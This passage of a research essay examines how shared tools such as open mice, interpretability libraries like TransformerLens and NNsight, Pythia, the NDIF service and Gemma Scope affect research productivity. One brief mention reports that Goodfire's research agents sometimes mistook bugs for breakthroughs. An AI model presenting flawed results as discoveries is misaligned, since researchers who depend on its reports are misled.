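Selection is less of a concern for these mice than for a typical deposit at ATCC, because the agreements covered every mouse made with a given technique, whether or not anyone was using it. But the agreements came about partly because academics wanted the mice. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted when DuPont would give way, and they found no significant rise in citations beforehand, though their year-by-year estimates are imprecise. According to *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion,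 2010), patenting by companies that used Cre-lox mice does not seem to have responded to the 1998 agreement, which covered only non-profit research. If the mice had merely become fashionable that year, companies would probably have used them more too.

### Newcomers and new topics

Murray and colleagues then split the citations by whether the citing article had a new senior author or new keywords. A senior author was new if they had never cited that mouse before, and a keyword was new if no earlier article citing the mouse had carried it. The indexing service chose the keywords, so authors could not make their work look more original by picking unusual ones.

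| What they counted | Change among those new to the mouse | Change among those already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (could be chance) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (could be chance) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

This pattern plausibly arises because a laboratory that already has a mouse can keep using it at little additional cost and tends to stay within its speciality, while a laboratory in another field has to pay for access before it knows whether its idea will work. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), costly access favours ideas that scientists have already proven. Cheaper access therefore makes the most difference to speculative projects.

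Murray and colleagues also offer a small model of how openness keeps a line of research going. In the model, α is the chance that the scientist already doing the research wants to take the obvious next step, and ϕ is the chance that an outsider takes it if that scientist does not. The work continues with probability α + (1 − α)ϕ. If α is 0.6, the line stalls 40% of the time when outsiders have no access, and 20% of the time when access gives an outsider a 50% chance of picking it up.

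*Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reports a stricter test that makes the evidence for new topics look less secure. When citations to the treated mice are allowed to follow their own trend, total citations rise by about 15% at first and by a further 5% a year. The initial rise is 12% for new authors and 13% for new keywords, but either could be due to chance. Citations by new and returning authors then grow at almost the same rate, 5.2% and 4.6% a year. All the estimates still favour newcomers and new topics, but the evidence that use of the mice increased is stronger than the evidence that they were used for a wider range of work.

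Even so, both studies suggest that shared tools need not narrow a field. In the mouse study, the additional citations came mainly from outside the familiar topics and established users. We would expect the opposite if cheap materials had drawn everyone towards the same few questions. Similarly, Furman and Stern found that after the transfers, citations from articles that spanned several subjects more than doubled, while citations from single-subject articles fell by about a quarter.

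These measures describe the range of work done with each material, but neither study measured the range of methods in a field. If every laboratory gave up its own mice for one popular strain, that strain would quickly gain new authors and keywords, while the field would come to depend on a single strain. Critics of SAEs have more reason to worry about this kind of narrowing. Some of the newcomers in the mouse study may have been experienced mouse geneticists who were new only to that particular mouse.

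### The supply of new mice

Openness could also discourage people from making new tools. If anyone can order a mouse from a catalogue, the scientist who spent 18 months creating it can no longer ask for co-authorship in return for sharing it. But more people will use the mouse and cite the article about it. In the published version of the mouse study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

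This result is encouraging for alignment research, where most people who publish tools aren't paid by their users. But it concerns new mice that scientists made with existing techniques. DuPont had invented Cre-lox before anyone asked it to relax its terms, and it gave up little commercially because the agreement covered only non-profit research. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would invest in the next technique if it expected to have to share it.

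Increasing returns would last only if newcomers also added to the supply of tools. A finding that the supply of new mice did not fall is compatible with this, but only a rise in line with the number of users would support it.

### How far the evidence carries over to alignment research

A citation shows at most that someone used a material, and the use may have led nowhere. Researchers also cited articles based on contaminated cell lines. Citations can rise for one material because they fall for another, which would not help biology as a whole. Furman and Stern ruled out such a shift only for closely related articles by the same authors.

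In the mouse study, such a shift would have been almost impossible to see. The 130 treated mice received about 1,700 citations a year in total, so a 30% rise is roughly 500. The knock-out mice received about 40,000. If every additional citation had come from a scientist who would otherwise have used a knock-out mouse, the knock-out total would have fallen by only about 1%. The comparison group was therefore too large for such switching to distort the 30% estimate much, but for the same reason the study cannot be used to distinguish additional research from research that merely moved from one kind of mouse to another. The same problem would arise with a popular interpretability library, because a count of the papers that use it would include many that researchers would have written anyway with other software.

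Mice and cells are also scarcer than software, because somebody has to breed and ship each mouse, and a careless laboratory can contaminate a cell line. Comparing the two kinds of treated mice suggests how much this scarcity matters. Scientists could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, so the agreement mainly removed the legal risk, and citations to them rose by 27%. Citations to Cre-lox mice, which had been much harder to obtain, rose by 47%. They more than doubled in basic research journals and did not change in applied ones. The increase for Onco mice was in applied journals, where DuPont's claim on later products had been the bigger deterrent.

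The benefit of opening something up therefore seems to depend on what was keeping people out. By that reasoning, releasing the parameters of a closed model should do more for alignment research than publishing a linear probe, because both are easy to copy but only the model was out of reach. Authentication may carry over to alignment research better than physical supply does. A researcher who downloads an SAE still needs to know whether the labels on its latents are accurate, and without shared authentication, each user would have to repeat the work of checking them.

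Neither study measures output per researcher as a field grows. Both compare materials within biology, whereas Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes, so cheaper access could widen the use of each tool even if attention narrows as a field grows. The mouse figures do allow a rough estimate of the change in citations per senior author. Across the whole sample, about 11.7 new senior authors and 3.9 returning ones cited each mouse in an average year. Increases of 38% in new authors and 13% in returning ones would raise the total by about 32%, while citations rose by 30%. Citations per senior author therefore hardly changed, and the growth seems to have come from more laboratories using each mouse, with each laboratory publishing about as much on it as before.

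## TransformerLens and the interpretability libraries that followed

Nanda wrote TransformerLens, one of the most widely used libraries in mechanistic interpretability, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. Researchers there used an internal tool called Garcon to examine models, and he could find no free software like it.

TransformerLens dates from 2022 and takes much of its interface from Garcon. An early page of its documentation, *Transformer Lens*, gives the main aim as minimizing the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result.

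Once the library has loaded an open-weight model, the researcher can save ("cache") its activations or change them through hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a named point in the model. When the computation reaches that point, the function receives the activations, and the rest of the model uses whatever it returns.

TransformerLens now covers more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families, which are groups of models with the same internal design. Two software engineers, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson, maintain it.

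### An activation-patching experiment

In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. In a standard example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher wants to know which attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, are responsible. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

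1. Run the sentence and record the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
2. Run an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John", and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output at the last word with the output saved from the altered sentence.
4. Record how far the difference in scores has moved, then repeat the third step for each of the other heads.

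If the difference falls sharply, the head was helping the model to choose "Mary", which a linear probe could not show.

| Task | Without a library | With TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| Find a head's output | Read the model's source code, which varies between models | Use a standard name |
| Save the outputs | Write functions that copy activations while the model runs | Make one call |
| Separate the heads | Work out which numbers in a layer's combined output belong to which head | The library has already separated them |
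| Replace one head's output | Write the replacement, attach it, and remove it before the next run | Write the replacement; the library attaches and removes it |
| Match the two sentences | Check that both have the same number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads | The same |

Many mistakes in this work do not stop the program. A researcher who selects the wrong block of numbers will patch the wrong head and still get a plausible result.

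In *MURANO*, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment on a batch of such sentences, holding all the other heads at their original outputs. The three heads whose replacement lowered the difference most were the three that an earlier study had identified as copying the right name. But when they replaced those three heads' outputs with averages, the difference in scores barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. The model may have other heads that can do the same job. Someone who had stopped after the first test could easily have concluded that the three heads were indispensable, so it is valuable to make a second test easy to run.

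### Common names or exact behaviour

Until 2026, TransformerLens could offer one set of names across models because its developers had rewritten every model in a single format. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two drawbacks of this approach: each new architecture needs handwritten code, and the rewritten model may not produce quite the same numbers as the original.

The mismatches can be very small. Mixtral, for instance, passes each token to only a few of its many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which ones it chooses, and the error then grows. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of Mixtral at reduced numerical precision, in which errors in the output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size would not matter in the experiment with Mary and John, where the scores differed by about 3.5, but it could matter to someone looking for very small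 effects.

NNsight, a library that is also the interface to a remote computing service, avoids the mismatch by running the original code distributed by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. But the names in that code vary by model. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one model fails on the other.

Researchers who use the original code also depend on Hugging Face not to change it. Layers in Llama and Qwen models used to return several items, with the activations first. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's software, they began returning only the activations. Code that selected the first item could then get the activations for only the first text in a batch, with no error message. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

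Dumas's own library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of NNsight. It leaves the original model unchanged but gives its parts standard names, so that `model.layers_output[5]` means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. Whenever it loads a model, it runs a few tests to check, for example, that activations have the expected shape and that changing them changes the output. The tests caught the problem with version 4.54 on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that may miss subtler bugs.

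*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced a similar solution in April 2026. The new version keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter that translates the architecture's names into the library's own. Developers write one adapter per architecture, which then covers every model that uses it. This is largely why coverage could grow from about 200 models to 9,000 while the number of architecture families only roughly doubled.

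| Approach | Standard names | Original numbers | Work that keeps coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite each model (TransformerLens 1 and 2) | Yes | Nearly | Rewriting each new architecture |
| Run the original code (NNsight) | No | Yes | Each researcher adapts to each architecture |
| Rename parts of the original (nnterp, TransformerLens 3) | Yes | Yes | Updating the translations when Hugging Face changes its code |

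The third approach is better for most purposes, but it still needs maintenance. *AGENTS.md*, TransformerLens' instructions for AI coding agents, warns that every minor Hugging Face release can break the adapters. The redesign also created work for existing users. Earlier versions simplified a model's parameters while loading it, which left its predictions the same but changed some activations. Version 3 does this only on request, so researchers repeating an old experiment have to switch on a compatibility mode to get matching activations, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

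### Libraries that connect other libraries

A single interpretability project may need one library to read activations, another for SAEs and a third for linear probes. Makou and colleagues point out that researchers then have to translate names between libraries and convert each library's outputs into a form the next can use. Their tool, Murano, is meant to do this for researchers. It arranges an experiment as a series of steps, each with declared inputs and outputs.

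Murano runs on nnterp, which runs on NNsight, which runs on Hugging Face's code. It adds few new operations. Makou and colleagues, who developed Murano, compared it with seven other tools on seven kinds of operation, and each kind had direct support in at least one of the others. TransformerLens directly supported four, and users could do the other three with a companion library or some code of their own. Only Murano supported all seven directly, though its developers chose the categories.

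*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in research on circuits. A circuit is the small part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. Researchers have published many methods for finding circuits, testing them and using them to alter a model, but usually with separate code for each paper and in incompatible formats. The paper's library, CircuitKIT, puts 13 methods of finding circuits, six main tests and seven uses into a common format.

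A common format could save researchers work. Connecting each of 13 methods directly to each of 13 tests and uses would take 169 pieces of conversion code. With a common format, each method, test or use needs only one connection, or 26 in all. Adding a fourteenth method would then take one new connection instead of 13. A common format therefore keeps the work of combining people's research from rising quickly as an agenda grows, and it lets everybody else use each newcomer's method with little extra effort, which is the kind of contribution that increasing returns require.

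However, the benefit depends on people using the same format, and Murano and CircuitKIT each have their own. They are also built on different software. CircuitKIT uses version 2 of TransformerLens, although version 3 had come out about three months earlier, and its developers still have to switch. A researcher who wanted to find a circuit with CircuitKIT and study it further in Murano would need more conversion code.

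Some of this variety is useful specialisation. Meyer moved TransformerLens's SAE code to a separate library, SAELens, whose developers could concentrate on it. NNsight and the early TransformerLens made opposite compromises, and researchers with different needs had good reasons to prefer each. But TransformerLens 3 and nnterp now do much the same job, and their development overlapped. Meyer already had a proof of concept for the new TransformerLens when he sought funding for it in 2025, and Dumas published nnterp that November. This looks like the duplication that Jones and Williams call stepping on toes, though nnterp was useful in the months before TransformerLens 3 was ready. Murano and CircuitKIT overlap less, because only CircuitKIT focuses on circuits. The more serious risk is that each new connecting library adds a format instead of replacing one.

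### What maintenance costs

Joseph Bloom maintained TransformerLens after Nanda, and Meyer took over part-time shortly before version 2. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many proposed changes had been waiting a long time for a reply. In his first month he dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 contributors. Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back.

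The sums are small. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work on the new version and $3,000 for a less experienced colleague. Raising $30,000 in total would have let him manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda funded the first two months and declared a conflict of interest, because he had created the library and some of his projects would benefit.

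Going by these figures, the library seems to need roughly one full-time maintainer, plus volunteers. In the model of shared tools, the tool took ten researcher-years of work a year. If it actually takes one, the break-even size falls from 25 researchers to 2.5.

But a library that takes little work does very little to produce increasing returns. If it takes a fixed one researcher-year of work and the model's other values are unchanged, output per person peaks at about four researchers instead of 44. If volunteers' time tripled that work, the peak would still come at about 13. In a larger agenda, increasing returns would have to come from newcomers improving the tools.

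The record on that is mixed. The 20 contributors in Meyer's first month improved the library for everyone. But Larson says that under the old design, support for new models lagged behind the field while requests for particular models piled up. Some of the growth in users therefore made more work for the maintainers. Adapters should make it easier for users to add the models they want, but it is too early to know whether many will.

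### Adoption and time saved

TransformerLens is popular. A commenter on Manifund counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on it in 2025, including some from the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), an entry in a software index, lists 19,350 downloads a week at the end of April 2026.

The download figure is a poor measure of the number of users. Many projects reinstall their software automatically every time someone changes the code. A project that tests ten changes a day on three versions of Python could account for 210 downloads a week without any new user. Download counters often include this traffic, as pepy.tech's *torchlens* (2026) does for a similar library. The repositories are better evidence of adoption, but some are probably abandoned or were only exercises.

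Callum McDougall, who wrote the interpretability tutorials for the training programme ARENA, called the library "invaluable" to the programme's creation. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed 23 people in about 2022 about open-source software for machine learning in general. Interviewees said it made experiments faster and encouraged people to settle on the same methods. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also concluded that ease of use affects which problems researchers choose. Something similar may have happened with circuits. Seth and colleagues say that the search for them has been largely confined to a few standard tasks, such as the one with Mary and John, because matched pairs of sentences are hard to construct. Convenient examples can therefore save researchers time but also add to crowding.

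None of this measures productivity, but Makou and colleagues come closest to measuring effort by counting the statements of code that experiments take in Murano and NNsight. The experiment on attention heads took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in NNsight, an SAE experiment took 13 and 24, and adding a direction to a model's activations took 10 and 14. Makou and colleagues chose the examples, and they say they did not measure users' time or errors. Because the count compares two libraries, it also does not show how much either saves over starting from scratch.

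For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, and tried to run the code. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Common causes were problems with loading the model, activation shapes and software setup. A good library should prevent many of these failures, but depending on one can also cause them, because old code may stop working when the library changes. The study did not compare research done with and without a library.

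### Shared libraries when AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the routine code that TransformerLens was meant to spare researchers. One example is IRTK, a library inspired by TransformerLens. Its page credits Opus, one of Anthropic's models, with the initial version and lists more than 170 modules and 4,000 tests. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt. Researchers then have trouble finding existing tools, so Lin and colleagues have started a public directory of them.

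Agents reduce the work of maintaining a shared tool as well as the work of writing a private one. Suppose they cut all the time spent on tools in the earlier model by 80%. Researchers with their own tools would spend 10% of their time on them, users of the shared tool would spend 2%, and maintenance would take two researcher-years. The break-even size would still be 25 people, because maintenance time and the time saved per user would shrink by the same proportion. But for an agenda of 100 people, the shared tool would increase research time by only about 7%, from 90 researcher-years to 96, compared with 60% in the earlier model, from 50 to 80.

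This assumes that checking code gets faster at the same rate as writing it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that human checking was the main bottleneck when it used agents for research. Its agents sometimes mistook bugs for breakthroughs. Goodfire used models of the GPT-5 generation, and newer ones are considerably better. Still, if each researcher with private tools had to spend another tenth of the year checking them, while the shared tool's maintainers did that work once for everyone, the gain from sharing would rise from 7% to 20%.

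TransformerLens's instructions for agents emphasize such checks. A new adapter must come with a test that its outputs match those of the original Hugging Face model, and an agent may not dismiss a discrepancy as rounding error without evidence. IRTK may have more tests than most research code, but a user can't tell from the number of tests how many compare its results with an independent reference.

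Checking code is becoming easier too. Bai and colleagues' agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified in the 30 projects, and 51 that they had missed. The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. If agents can reliably check private code, correctness will become a weaker reason to share a library.

Agents can easily convert files between formats, but comparability is harder to replace because researchers still have to agree on what to measure. Seth and colleagues note that a circuit's score depends on what the researcher substitutes for the rest of the model, such as zeros or average activations, and that changing this choice can reverse the ranking of methods. Two laboratories with correct code could therefore disagree about which method is best. Makou and colleagues also repeated a published study of linear probes and found that one accuracy differed from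 the original by 10.5 percentage points. If separate implementations can differ by that much, a five-point improvement in a new paper may come from the code rather than the method.

The people who build interpretability agents generally give them existing tools. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent starts with a model already loaded in TransformerLens and a folder of helper code to read. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) has a ready-made toolkit and instructions to test its ideas by patching. More specialised tools may not help. Barez and colleagues report that agents got no clear benefit from activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

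Nobody appears to have published a 2026 measurement of how much a shared library helps researchers or agents. A study could give two groups of agents, one with a tested library and one without, the same experiments and count the correct results each produced per hour of human checking.

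## Open models and shared access to large ones

A library for reading activations is useful only to people with a model to read them from. Researchers can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, or send their experiment to a machine that already holds a copy.

### Pythia, a set of models built for research

Companies that release open-weight models usually publish only the finished parameters, which reveal little about how a model learned what it did. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained a set of models to make that easier to study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes these models, which come in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

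EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at different points in training. Ten come from the first 512 steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. At the time, no comparable set of models offered more than 30 checkpoints for every model in it. The Pythia models were also trained on the same texts in the same order, and anyone can look up which texts had been used by a given checkpoint. If a small and a large Pythia model behave differently at step 20,000, a difference in training data can't be the reason.

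Biderman and colleagues used this to study how a model's accuracy on a question depends on how often the relevant terms occur in its training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models largely lacked it. They also repeated the last 7% or 21% of some models' training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted test. Somebody with only the finished model would have had to train from the beginning to run this experiment.

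In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used Pythia to study which findings about one model are likely to hold for another. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. For each head, Trott measured the share of attention that each token gave to its predecessor and averaged it over a sentence. Other researchers had already trained the four Pythia sizes in the study, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, from nine different random starts each. Trott examined 16 checkpoints from every run, for a total of 576 model versions. Because the models were already trained, a 2022 Mac laptop was enough for the analysis.

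Heads of this kind appeared at about the same time in every model, around step 1,000, after training on roughly two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models the heads appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger. Their positions varied considerably, even between models that differed only in their random start. Claims about when such heads appear therefore carried over from one Pythia model to another much better than claims about where they are. Trott measured only where the heads attended, which does not establish what they contribute to the model's output.

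### Many studies of the same model

Findings are easier to combine when researchers study models with the same parameters. If one group reports that a certain attention head in GPT-2 small copies names, a second group can examine that head, and a third can use it as a known answer when testing a new method. Makou and colleagues tested Murano this way.

A shared model also makes it easier to repeat a study. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports a replication of earlier work on how models handle statements that contradict facts they have learned. Many of the original scripts needed significant changes before they would run. But the models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, were the same, so if the results had differed, the parameters could not have been the cause. The replication also included Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the findings held for a newer model.

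Each study of a model makes that model more useful to the next researcher, which could produce increasing returns but also leads to lock-in. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods on 720 specially trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, uses that model because experiments on it are quick and existing tools support it, including the SAEs that Google DeepMind published. These are good reasons for a single project, but if every project chooses this way, the best-studied model attracts most of the new studies, whether or not it resembles the models people care about.

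Researchers risk ending up with detailed knowledge of only one model. Trott compares this with cognitive science, which has long drawn too many of its participants from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. The problem is worse for alignment than for a purely descriptive science, because developers keep replacing their models. A fact that holds only for GPT-2 small does little to help someone decide whether a new model is safe. Repeating a known experiment on a different model can teach researchers something that another experiment on the first model cannot, even though it may look like duplication.

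The standard of evidence for whether a finding carries over to other models is still low. The checklist that Bai and colleagues used to assess interpretability research includes whether a finding holds on a new model, but one successful example is enough to pass. Trott suggests that researchers also state which part of a finding they expect to carry over. It might be what a component does, when it appears in training, where it sits, how it interacts with other components, or what pattern its parameters form. Several of these carry over for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths.

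### The models that researchers study

Nobody seems to have published a count of the models used in mechanistic interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026. Counts for related or earlier work all show some concentration on particular models.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what language models learn about grammar. BERT, a Google model from 2018, accounted for 30% of roughly 3,000 results. The four most-studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT), all from 2018 or 2019, accounted for 62%. Graichen and colleagues think BERT's early release partly explains its share. Their figures cover several years of work, however, and they say researchers have begun to use a wider range of models.

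*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about existing models, is more recent but covers more than interpretability. Its developers used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2024 and 2025. They included only the 15% or so of papers that seemed most relevant from their abstracts and reviews. In the 2025 papers, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families were the most popular language models. Most findings rested on one model and one dataset, though a few covered as many as 19 models.

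Researchers also tend to study weak models. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that much research still relies on small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token, and that the results may not transfer to realistic use.

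Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that hardware is part of the reason. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory on GPUs, the processors that run large models. No single GPU has that much, so a researcher has to split the model across many GPUs and make the experiment work on the pieces.

### How NNsight runs an experiment remotely

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that hosts large open models for many researchers to share. Researchers use it through the NNsight library. NDIF began with a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation to Northeastern University, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA is the supercomputing centre in Illinois whose machines NDIF uses.

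An example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B while the model completes the phrase "The truth is the".

1. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary Python on a laptop, naming a layer and setting three of its neurons to 10.
2. NNsight does not run these lines immediately. It records them as an intervention graph, a description of which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results.
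3. If the researcher has added `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. NDIF carries out the researcher's operations in between the model's own.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`. Here these are the model's scores for the next word, and the change makes it produce a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

Returning only the requested values matters because activations are large. Pythia 12B has 36 layers, each producing 5,120 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, one text of 2,048 tokens yields about 755 megabytes of activations, and 100 such texts yield about 75 gigabytes. If the researcher wants only the difference between two scores, NDIF can calculate it where the model runs and return one number per text. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, had to send activations to the user's computer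 for editing and then back. In a test of activation patching on identical hardware, NDIF was much faster.

The graph also lets several people safely use one copy of a model. NDIF users cannot change the shared parameters, and one person's intervention does not affect anyone else's results. By contrast, Anthropic's internal tool Garcon ran whatever code a researcher wrote, so each user needed a separate copy.

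Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a dedicated machine. Larger models took longer to load on the dedicated machine. NDIF already had its models loaded, but communication added a roughly constant delay to each remote experiment. Activation patching ran faster on NDIF for models with three billion parameters or more, and more slowly for smaller ones. The tests did not measure how long a request might wait behind other users' requests.

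NDIF hosts models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. More than 100 universities and laboratories participate, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. NDIF's *The Fabric* says computing is free for education and research, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one.

### The European pilot

In 2025 a team working within a master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested whether Europe could have a similar service. The team received 29 applications for the pilot, which ran from 12 May to 25 June, and chose 16 researchers from seven countries (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*).

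The main server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters used five of them, a version with eight billion used two, and GPT-2 small used the last one. Models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 small occupied a whole one even though its parameters need at most half a gigabyte. Requests ran in the order they arrived.

Use was light at first but rose to more than 700 requests on one day in late June, near the end of the project. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and those spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes, apparently because some users needed the data itself, which was large, and the connection was slow. The team also tried a conventional university supercomputer, but it was a poor fit because it gives each user a fixed period of computing time, and a shared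 model has to stay loaded all day.

About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person more than 50%. These shares are consistent with only six replies, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded. People who found the service useful may also have been more willing to answer. The estimates are encouraging but can't support a precise figure for time saved.

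Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the eight-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary laptop, so lack of hardware does not fully explain why researchers study small models. Speed, familiarity and the amount of earlier work on GPT-2 probably matter too, and the crashes may have put people off the largest model. Many of the requests for additional models were for small ones, such as Qwen and Gemma 3.

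### Queues and the cost per user

Extra downloads of Pythia slow nobody's work, but each new user of a hosted model can slow the others unless capacity grows.

Suppose a cluster costs $120,000 a year and runs one request at a time, taking a minute on average. It can run 480 requests in an eight-hour day. If each researcher sends 20 a day, 24 researchers would use its whole capacity. A researcher with a private cluster would leave it idle for 96% of that time, so sharing makes sense.

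If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait for N researchers:

Average wait in minutes = N/(24 − N)

The table values researchers' time at $1 a minute over 220 working days and assumes that they do nothing useful while they wait.

| Researchers | Share of capacity in use | Average wait per request | Cluster cost per user | Cost of waiting per user | Total per user |
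|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 20 seconds | $20,000 | $1,500 | $21,500 |
| 12 | 50% | 1 minute | $10,000 | $4,400 | $14,400 |
| 18 | 75% | 3 minutes | $6,700 | $13,200 | $19,900 |
| 22 | 92% | 11 minutes | $5,500 | $48,400 | $53,900 |

The cost per user is lowest at about 12 researchers, when the cluster is idle half the time. An administrator who looked only at the cluster's budget would keep adding users well past that point. People can do other work while they wait, but even if that cut the cost of waiting from a dollar a minute to 50 cents, the best number would rise only to about 14.

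New users have little reason to consider the delay they cause others. A nineteenth researcher would wait 76 minutes a day but would add 288 minutes to the combined daily wait of the other 18. This crowding occurs even if all 19 are working on different problems.

Demand also comes in bursts, as it did in the European pilot. If 12 researchers each sent 40 requests a day instead of 20 before a conference deadline, requests would arrive as fast as the cluster could run them, and the queue would keep growing. AI agents could make this worse, because one researcher's agents might easily send hundreds of requests a day, although they can run some of them at night, when the cluster would otherwise be idle.

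Adding capacity solves the problem, and larger services have some advantage. Two clusters with separate queues and 12 users each would cost $14,400 per user, the same as before. If the 24 researchers shared one queue for both clusters, a request could go to whichever was free, so the average wait would fall from a minute to 20 seconds and the cost per user to about $11,500. This works only if both clusters run the same model, which is another reason for researchers to concentrate on a few models. But no cluster can serve more than 24 such researchers, so the cost per user can't fall below $5,000 however large the service becomes.

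### Closed models remain out of reach

Neither downloads nor NDIF gives outsiders access to the internals of the strongest closed models. In the *Modelpedia* catalogue, closed models have almost no interventional findings, meaning results from changing something inside a model and recording the effect. An outsider can test whether a closed model completes the sentence about Mary and John correctly, but cannot find out which heads are responsible.

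Open-weight models are a reasonable substitute for closed ones when researchers are studying something that many models have in common. They are a weaker substitute for studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems or results from a company's own training methods. In those cases, only the company's employees may be able to examine the model directly, however good the public tools are.

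Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access as NDIF without releasing their models' parameters. A researcher would send an intervention graph, and the company would run it on its own machines and return the requested values. The company would have to decide which values were safe to return, since large numbers of activations might help a competitor copy the model. Queues would also be a more expensive problem for the company than for NDIF, because GPUs running researchers' experiments cannot serve paying customers at the same time.

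## Gemma Scope: one laboratory trains the components for everyone

Researchers can read an open model's activations, but they still need a way to interpret them. SAEs are one way, though a full set for a large model is expensive to train. Google DeepMind has trained such sets for its own open models and given them away, first as Gemma Scope in July 2024 and then as Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

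### How an SAE rewrites activations

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a list of latent strengths, f. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them like this:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the weights W and the constants b in training. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training tries to minimise

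loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + p × (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second adds a penalty, p, for every latent that is not zero.

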